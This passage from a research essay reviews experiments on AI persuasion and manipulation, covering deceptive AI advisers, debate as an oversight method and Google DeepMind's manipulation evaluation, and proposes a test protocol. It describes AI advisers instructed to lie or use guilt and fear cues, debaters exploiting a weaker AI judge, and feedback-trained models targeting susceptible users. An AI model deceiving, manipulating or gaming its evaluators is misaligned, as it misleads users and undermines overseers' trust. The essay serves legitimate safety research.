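Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the listeners above, d′ = 1.28 − 1.04, or about 0.25. Someone who couldn't tell the two kinds of argument apart would score 0.

| Listeners | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | d′ |
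|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 85% | 0.25 |
| Wary | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Very suspicious | 15% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

The trusting, wary and very suspicious listeners are equally good at recognising a sound argument, and differ only in how much it takes to convince them. A warning label that turned trusting listeners into wary ones would widen the gap from 5 points to 10 without making anyone better at recognising a sound argument.

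A low d′ doesn't show that the chatbot bypassed anyone's reason, so researchers again need a plain page for comparison. If readers of the page score 1.5 and the chatbot's listeners score 0.25, the conversation probably interfered with the listeners' judgement. If the readers also score 0.25, there was hardly any judgement to interfere with, and researchers can't tell from the test how the chatbot persuaded people.

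### Advice from an AI that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied listeners in roughly this position. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

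After answering all 30 questions, each participant discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, then answered those five again. The adviser was an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. The first four conversations established its track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

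In the first experiment, with 123 students, the AI was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students but without the feedback. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned whether participants got feedback and dropped the version of the AI that was right half the time. Its fifth question was the one each participant had most confidently got right, so the AI had to talk people out of a correct answer. Some participants received only a *static hint*, a single message stating the AI's answer without reasons.

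The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. All 263 listeners received feedback. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
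| 3: AI, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied more on an AI that had been right when they got feedback, but without feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be chance. The students had no way to find out that the AI was wrong, so they can't have been ignoring its record. They also seem to have trusted it from the beginning, since a run of correct answers made it only modestly more persuasive, if at all.

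Even after feedback, many people trusted the AI when they shouldn't have. In the first experiment, people rated the AI that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that participants this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. People also couldn't tell why the AI had been wrong. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been following instructions to mislead them.

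Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint. In the third experiment, 42% of people switched overall after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. But feedback about the adviser's record had a similar effect in both cases, so people may have learned how reliable the AI's answers were rather than come to trust it through conversation.

Across the five conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often knew too little to explain even a correct answer, so by explaining they lost the credibility they had earned. For example, one adviser argued for a correct answer by claiming that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

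### Did true answers have an advantage?

A *truth advantage* is how much more often an arguer persuades people when the claim is true than when it is false. To estimate it, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record could not distort the comparison. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% when it was false, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, close to the trusting listeners' 0.25.

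The advantage of true claims depended on how confident people were in their own answers. A true claim was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one among people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive among those who were 90% confident. A confident person who is right probably knows something that conflicts with the AI's case, but people are more likely to ask an AI for advice when they are unsure.

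Some of the advantage may also come from the AI rather than the listeners. Across the experiments, the models abandoned their position in 8% of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Without the conversations in which a model gave up, the pooled advantage was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Jones and colleagues add that the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the model may argue better for answers it would give anyway.

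In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33% of the time, a d′ of about 0.8. GPT-5 persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63% of the time, a d′ of about 0.4. The difference in d′ was too uncertain to establish that listeners judge people better than they judge AI, though one reason to expect this is that a fluent liar would give them fewer clues.

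### Listeners who know some of the answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that people became more resistant to a deceptive AI. Participants answered ten two-choice questions for money while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for successful persuasion. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was truthful and 45.7% when it was deceptive.

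Agreement with Claude's deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the quiz, while agreement with its truthful ones did not fall reliably. Agreement with human persuaders did not decline for either kind of argument. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude after catching it arguing for answers they knew to be wrong. People may also have tired of Claude's repetitive style, but that alone should have reduced agreement with its truthful arguments too, unless people accepted those mainly because they already knew the answers.

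Prior knowledge probably explains much of the contrast with Jones and colleagues, whose participants got about half the questions right. People who took Liu and colleagues' quiz alone got 70% right, and some of the questions were easy, such as whether Martin Luther King or Aretha Franklin sang "I Dreamed a Dream". Liu and colleagues' participants also had money at stake, and those with a partner knew that the partner's advice might not help.

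The results still don't show that Claude's arguments helped people judge its answers. Someone taking the quiz alone would have agreed with a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 1.06. With Claude arguing, people chose the right answer 82% of the time when it was truthful and the wrong answer 45% of the time when it was deceptive, which also gives a d′ of about 1.06. On this rough calculation from group averages, the conversations made people more willing to accept whatever Claude said, but no better at telling when it was right.

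### Can a second AI help people judge?

Developers face the same difficulty when they train models on people's ratings. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a language model on human approval could make evaluators more likely to accept its answers without making those answers more accurate. One possible remedy is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. Irving and colleagues hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than defending one.

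Early results depended on who could see the evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges could not. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan's team found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Jones and colleagues report that Khan's team also tested a single AI adviser and found that greater persuasive skill reduced the advantage of the truth. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer alone.

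More recent experiments have used people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people recruited online to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

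The single adviser's arguments did little to help judges tell when it was right. When it disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched 74.7% of the time if the adviser was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.65. The harm was greatest among judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell to about 56% with the single adviser but rose to 71% with debate.

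Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant judged one exchange, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

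This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged a debate, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is 57.6% plus or minus about 10 points, which includes 50%. They also began below chance and might have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway. More confident people were right more often, though. In a larger pool of people who had seen a debate, 74% of those who were at least 75% confident were right, compared with 61% overall.

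AI judges may not be good substitutes for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them.

Having a second AI criticise each argument could make the bypassing test more informative. Suppose the trusting listeners, who accept 90% of sound arguments and 85% of flawed ones without the critic, accept 80% and 40% with it. Their d′ has risen from 0.25 to about 1.1. They can weigh the reasons once someone points out the flaws, so their original problem was probably a lack of knowledge. If they instead accept 50% and 40%, their d′ is still 0.25, and the critic has only made them more suspicious. A flaw that both AIs miss may go unmentioned.

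### Substitutes for checking the arguments

When listeners can't judge an AI's arguments unaided, researchers can use a *planted-flaw test*. They add one error to a copy of a sound explanation and randomly assign people to read one of the two versions. In an explanation of a drug interaction, the error might be a misplaced decimal point in a dose, a study of the wrong drug, or a subtle mistake about how the liver breaks the drug down. Researchers could first present the explanations on a plain page to learn which errors people can detect, then test the chatbot with errors of that difficulty. But researchers can only plant flaws they would recognise, so they can't use this method to test mistakes that only a more capable AI would understand.

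Another option is to ask questions whose answers the researchers know and the listeners don't, as Jones and colleagues did. This tests whether people accept true conclusions, which is different from whether they accept good arguments. For example, GPT-5 argued for the correct answer to the billiard-ball question but repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on the shrunken Earth, when the right figure is about 0.04 mm. A listener who rejected the argument because of this mistake would have reasoned well but scored badly. This method also can't be used for unsettled questions, although with forecasts researchers can wait for the outcome.

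Experts can check more of an AI's arguments than other people can. If pharmacists moved 12 points after a sound explanation and 2 after a flawed one, while the daughter and people like her moved 12 points after both, the scores would show that the explanations differed in quality and that her group lacked the knowledge to notice. But the pharmacists' scores wouldn't show whether the chatbot had bypassed the daughter's reason, and on some questions there may be no human expert who can follow the AI's arguments.

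Knowing a subject may also protect people less than one would expect. Jones and colleagues found that students who rated their own expertise more highly answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking, were somewhat harder to persuade. Few of the students claimed advanced knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about professionals.

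Researchers can also leave the arguments aside and measure whether people's trust follows the AI's record:

calibration = reliance on an AI with a good record − reliance on an AI with a poor record.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, this difference was 67 − 21 = 46 points with feedback and 38 − 48 = −10 points without it. Good calibration would show that people respond to evidence about the AI, but not that they understood anything it told them, since people also adjusted their trust in static hints. It also wouldn't protect them from an adviser that tells the truth for months to prepare for one lie.

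### Is deferring to a reliable AI a use of reason?

Suppose the daughter has checked 20 of the chatbot's answers about her father's medicines with a pharmacist, who confirmed 19. She accepts its explanation of a drug interaction, though she cannot follow it. Her neighbour accepts the same explanation because it sounds confident. Both would have accepted a flawed version just as readily, so each has a d′ of 0. But the daughter has a good reason for her belief, and she would lose that reason if the pharmacist began to find mistakes.

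The simple *rule of succession* uses a past record to estimate the chance of another success as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). For the daughter's chatbot, this is 20/22, or about 91%. This estimate is reasonable only if the new question resembles the 20 she checked.

The same rule suggests that many participants in the third experiment reasoned better than their results imply. Those who received feedback had seen the helpful AI answer all four questions correctly, while two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Under the rule, the AI had a 5/6 chance of being right on the next question and the participant had an even chance. Because they disagreed on a question with two possible answers, the AI was about 83% likely to be right. The 67% who gave up a correct answer had therefore made a reasonable choice, even though it turned out to be wrong. If the AI had instead answered all four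 questions wrong, it was about 17% likely to be right, and the participant should have kept her own answer. An adviser that is always wrong on two-choice questions is very useful to someone who knows its record, because she can pick the other answer.

A critic could object that the daughter has not been rationally persuaded, because rational persuasion requires reasons she can recognise and assess, and the pharmacology gave her none. But she did recognise a reason in the chatbot's record, which she had put together herself.

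A person can use her reason in deciding to trust a chatbot even if its explanation does not persuade her rationally. If she relies only on its track record, the explanation should make little difference to whether she accepts the answer. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same track record, then giving one group the AI's answer alone and the other the answer with an explanation. If the explanation makes people more willing to accept true and false answers alike, it is probably persuading them through its fluency or length.

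In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, 81% of people who initially disagreed with the AI accepted its true answers and 48% accepted its false ones. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation raised acceptance of true answers by 56 points and of false ones by 16, which suggests that people could partly judge what they heard. But they had felt confident about these questions, and the analysis was exploratory.

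It is harder to say how far a record should carry over to other subjects. The daughter can learn little from the pharmacist's checks about the chatbot's advice on pensions, and even less about its advice on questions where its owner would gain from misleading her. Researchers could give an AI a good record on medicines and a poor one on pensions, then ask people to take its advice on both. Someone who trusts it equally on both has not based her trust on its record, even if her trust would seem well placed in a test on medicines alone.

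## How would one run the test on an actual AI system?

Developers already test whether their models manipulate people, but they mostly count manipulative phrases or measure how many people's minds the model changes. One of the largest published examples is Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

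### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Participants rated their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In the *explicit steering* group, its instructions required particular manipulative tactics. In the *non-explicit steering* group, they included the goal but no tactics, and prohibited deceiving people or making things up. Afterwards participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

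Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They measure it in two ways. *Propensity* is the share of the AI's responses that contain at least one of eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
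- false urgency or scarcity

*Efficacy* is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking with Gemini than after reading the cards.

A language model counted the cues in the policy conversations and found at least one in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% of those without. Yet policy outcomes did not differ significantly between these two groups, although both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did. Results on the other topics were mixed. In finance, explicit steering strengthened people's existing leanings more often, and in health it reversed their preferences more often.

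The policy comparison could have missed a moderate difference. If participants were split equally among the three subjects, each policy group had about 1,120 people, and each measure of belief change covered only those who started on one side. With 560 people per group and rates near 50%, a study would miss a true difference below about 6 percentage points more than half the time.

A smaller experiment found a similar pattern. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which an AI advised 233 people on purchases or on emotional problems such as conflicts. In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option when the AI had a hidden goal, and 41.5% when it also had a list of psychological tactics. With a neutral AI that tried to help, 12.8% did. About 86% of the people advised by the AI with only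 a hidden goal found it helpful, nearly the same share as for the neutral AI.

### Why these measures don't identify the route

Suppose a chatbot tells the daughter about a good trial of the shingles vaccine and adds that she would never forgive herself if her father fell ill. A cue counter would flag the appeal to guilt, even if she ignored it and changed her mind because of the trial. If the chatbot instead misled her with six carefully selected facts in a calm tone, the counter might find nothing.

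Changes in belief don't identify the route either, because good evidence changes beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include the effects of both persuasion and manipulation.

Combining the two measures doesn't solve the problem. The similar policy outcomes might mean that the cues did nothing and both versions of Gemini persuaded people with facts. But both versions were fluent and one-sided, and people may have responded to those features without weighing the facts. The experiment did not vary the quality of the arguments, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

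Correlations between individual cues and outcomes are also hard to interpret, because the cues were not randomly assigned. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, and maligning other groups with more, but Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a listener was already resisting.

### What other developers and regulators ask for

Other developers' documents also focus on outputs or the total amount of persuasion. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn conversations on election integrity and reported that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a persuasion test on nine controversial topics, scored by how far opinions shifted and how often persuasion succeeded.

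Google DeepMind has also added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks before releasing a model. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls this an exploratory capability level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

Developers of the most advanced AI models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers who follow the code must set measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities. Their evaluations must be reproducible, support sound conclusions about cause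 and effect, and apply outside the laboratory. Developers must also try hard to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against it deliberately underperforming.

The Code lets the developer choose the method. Its examples include benchmarks, simulations and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. A developer could apparently comply by measuring only how persuasive its model is.

The AI Act itself comes closer to the idea of bypassing rational agency. The European Commission's *Recital 29* covers techniques that impair people's autonomy, decision-making or free choice without their awareness, or in ways they can't resist. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even without intent to manipulate, but the threshold for violating it is high. The EU's AI Office has also planned to pay contractors to develop evaluation tools,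 and the EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* reports that one of the six parts of the €9.08 million tender concerned harmful manipulation.

### A combined protocol

A test of bypassing could keep much of Google DeepMind's design but vary the quality of the reasons as well as the AI's behaviour. Before running it, researchers would publish their analysis plan, including how large a loss of sensitivity to argument quality would count as a failure.

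Researchers should choose factual questions with a body of evidence that specialists agree on, such as how well a vaccine works. Specialists with no stake in the AI should compile a file of facts on both sides and grade how strongly each one supports its conclusion. Researchers then recruit people who are unsure about the question, so that their ratings can move in either direction. They also check that similar people can find the flaws in the weak evidence when asked.

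**Cross the arguments with the delivery.** The AI under test talks to four randomly assigned groups.

| | Neutral delivery | Enhanced delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong arguments** | A large randomised trial, described plainly | The same trial, with praise, guilt and a confident tone |
| **Weak arguments** | A small survey with no comparison group, described plainly | The same survey, with praise, guilt and a confident tone |

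Both sets of facts should be true and describe the same benefit, because people may otherwise respond to how attractive the conclusion is. The enhanced version should be as persuasive as the AI can make it without adding claims, such as a false deadline, which a fact-checker can catch. Developers could run the test on both the released product and a version with fewer safeguards, since the two may behave differently.

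To verify what the AI said, a language model from another developer lists every factual claim in the transcripts, and people check a random sample of its lists. The strong and weak versions should each contain only their assigned facts, and changing the delivery should leave those facts the same. Google DeepMind's cue counter could help check that the enhanced version used more guilt, but its eight cues don't include praise or a confident tone, so researchers would have to count those separately.

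In some conversations the AI will break the rules, for example by giving a strong fact in answer to a sceptic's questions when it was supposed to give only weak ones. Excluding these conversations would undo the random assignment, so the main analysis should count everyone in their assigned group. If the AI breaks the rules too often, the researchers should rewrite its instructions and start again.

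Two more groups read the strong or weak facts on a plain page without talking to the AI, which shows how sensitive people are to this evidence when nobody is trying to influence them. The page must present the same facts neutrally. In Google DeepMind's health studies, the comparison cards presented arguments as reviews from focus groups, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have made the cards unusually persuasive. If so, Gemini would have looked less influential. A final group talks with the AI about something unrelated, to show how much ratings change anyway.

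Right after the conversation, every participant rates the claim and makes a small decision based on it. They return a month later, and a computer assigns each of them a strong or weak counterargument to test whether their belief still responds to reasons.

In the debrief, participants learn which group they were in, what the AI was trying to do, and what the complete file says. The researchers then use a short quiz and a final rating to check that participants have understood and that any misleading influence has gone.

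Because the researchers choose the facts, this design can't detect an AI that misleads people by picking one-sided evidence. Detecting this requires the separate selection test, in which the AI has the whole file and the researchers record what it leaves out.

### How many people would it take?

The sample size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. They usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if an effect of that size exists. For two equal groups and a difference of *d* standard deviations, the number needed is

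people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.2 therefore requires about 393 people per group, or about 790 in total.

The central question is whether enhanced delivery changes the gap between strong and weak arguments, which is an interaction. Four group averages contribute random error instead of two, so each group must be twice as large. With twice as many groups, the total sample is four times as large. The point values in the table assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20.

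| Comparison | Effect | In points | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.2 | 4 | about 790 |
| Interaction across four groups | 0.2 | 4 | about 3,140 |
| Interaction across four groups | 0.1 | 2 | about 12,600 |

Detecting that enhanced delivery reduces a gap from 9 points to 7 takes four times as many people as detecting a reduction from 9 to 5, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

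At about 785 people per group, the test would need roughly 5,500 people for four AI groups, two plain-page groups and one group that has an unrelated conversation. That is a little over half the number Google DeepMind recruited. The delayed stage need not add many more. To find out whether enhanced delivery made people less responsive to counterarguments, researchers can average over the evidence participants first heard, so the 3,140 people in the AI groups can be divided into four new groups of 785. If 14% fail to return, as in the first of the debunking experiments, about 3,650 people would have to start in the AI groups.

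### Topics and messages are samples too

These calculations cover only the uncertainty from sampling people. A study of one vaccine could measure very precisely how an AI influences beliefs about that vaccine but reveal little about its influence on other topics.

Suppose enhanced delivery reduces the gap by 4 points on average, but the reduction varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. With *k* randomly chosen topics, the standard error from the choice of topics is 4/√*k*. Three topics give a standard error of 2.3 points and a margin of error of at least 4.5 points, even with a million participants. With 30 topics, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Adding topics doesn't require more participants, since each topic can have fewer.

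Google DeepMind's results suggest that this variation matters. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and outcomes in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Each country's policy study used only three policies, so it is weak evidence about politics in general.

A study should sample messages as well as people. If every conversation that uses strong evidence about the vaccine relies on the same trial, the results may reflect how easy that trial is to explain rather than how strong the evidence is. Researchers should prepare several strong and several weak sets of facts for each topic and assign them at random. Their statistical model should treat topics and fact sets as samples from larger populations, just as it treats people.

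### What each pattern of results would mean

The table shows invented results, measured in points of belief change, with strong arguments first and weak arguments second. The differences are assumed to be larger than chance would explain.

| Plain page | AI, neutral | AI, enhanced | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2 | 12 / 3 | 13 / 4 | Listeners stay about equally sensitive to quality, so there is no sign that this delivery bypasses their reason |
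| 10 / 2 | 12 / 3 | 14 / 12 | Enhanced delivery makes listeners much less sensitive to quality, which is the clearest evidence of bypassing |
| 10 / 2 | 12 / 3 | 18 / 9 | Listeners still weigh the reasons, but enhanced delivery adds 6 points whatever the reasons are |
| 10 / 2 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 | Enhanced delivery stops good arguments from working, perhaps because it annoys people |
| 10 / 2 | 12 / 11 | 13 / 12 | Something the two AI versions share, such as fluency or length, makes listeners less sensitive |
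| 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 11 / 11 | People can't tell these arguments apart or don't care about the topic, so only the effect of delivery can be measured |

Like any delivery effect, the extra 6 points in the 18 / 9 result count as bypassing only if the cue carries no information and listeners can know that.

The counterarguments presented a month later can change the verdict even if the first ratings show no problem. A smaller counterargument gap in the enhanced group would suggest that the delivery had made the belief harder to correct, provided both groups still held it about equally strongly.

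### Real and simulated listeners

Researchers have to measure belief changes in real people, though they could save money by having language models play the listeners while trying out the AI's instructions. When Google DeepMind generated synthetic conversations, Gemini used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also notes that most benchmarks for detecting manipulation and persuasion remain disconnected from what real people go on to do.

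Even real participants may not be typical. Google DeepMind recruited them through online work platforms, and people paid to complete tasks may read more patiently than someone with a worried parent and only ten minutes to spare. They may also guess what the researchers want. Letting them donate or invest part of their bonus makes them answer more seriously, though the sums are small.

Protecting participants can also exclude the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might have made them vulnerable to distress. That was a sensible precaution, but it means their results can't show how the AI would affect such people. This is a serious gap, because a deployed AI may single out susceptible users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues' finding that models optimised for human feedback learn to target the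 users most open to manipulation.

Five turns with an unfamiliar chatbot also can't reproduce months of advice from one that has learned a user's worries and earned her trust. King cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Monitoring after release could help. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed using data on real-world use to complement pre-release tests. Such data could reveal new tactics, but without random assignment it would be hard to tell how those tactics changed beliefs.

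### Misleading people for research

A test of manipulation has to expose some people to manipulation. Google DeepMind's researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements in their studies, and prevented participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window to look up the charities. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and complete a quiz about what had happened.

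The combined protocol is less deceptive if it uses only true facts, but an accurate survey with no comparison group may still mislead someone about a vaccine. For medical topics, researchers should therefore debrief people the same day and skip the delayed stage. They could use the month-long delay only for harmless fictional questions, though people may defend a belief about an invented city less stubbornly than one about their father's health.

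Researchers could also ask participants beforehand whether they accept that an AI might try to influence them in ways they won't learn about until the end. This respects their choice better than surprising them at the debriefing. The warning may make participants more suspicious, but it would do so equally in every group. In *Just the facts*, people still changed their minds after being told that the AI was trying to make them do so. The warning might lower the groups' average ratings below those in ordinary use. To check, researchers could compare ratings on a harmless topic between people who got the warning and people who didn't.

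Researchers cannot ethically test for some harms directly. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and that inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible. An experiment can show that guilt induced by a chatbot makes people less sensitive to evidence about a supplement they will never take. Researchers would have to infer from that result, and from what happens after release, whether the same chatbot would lead a frightened patient to refuse treatment.
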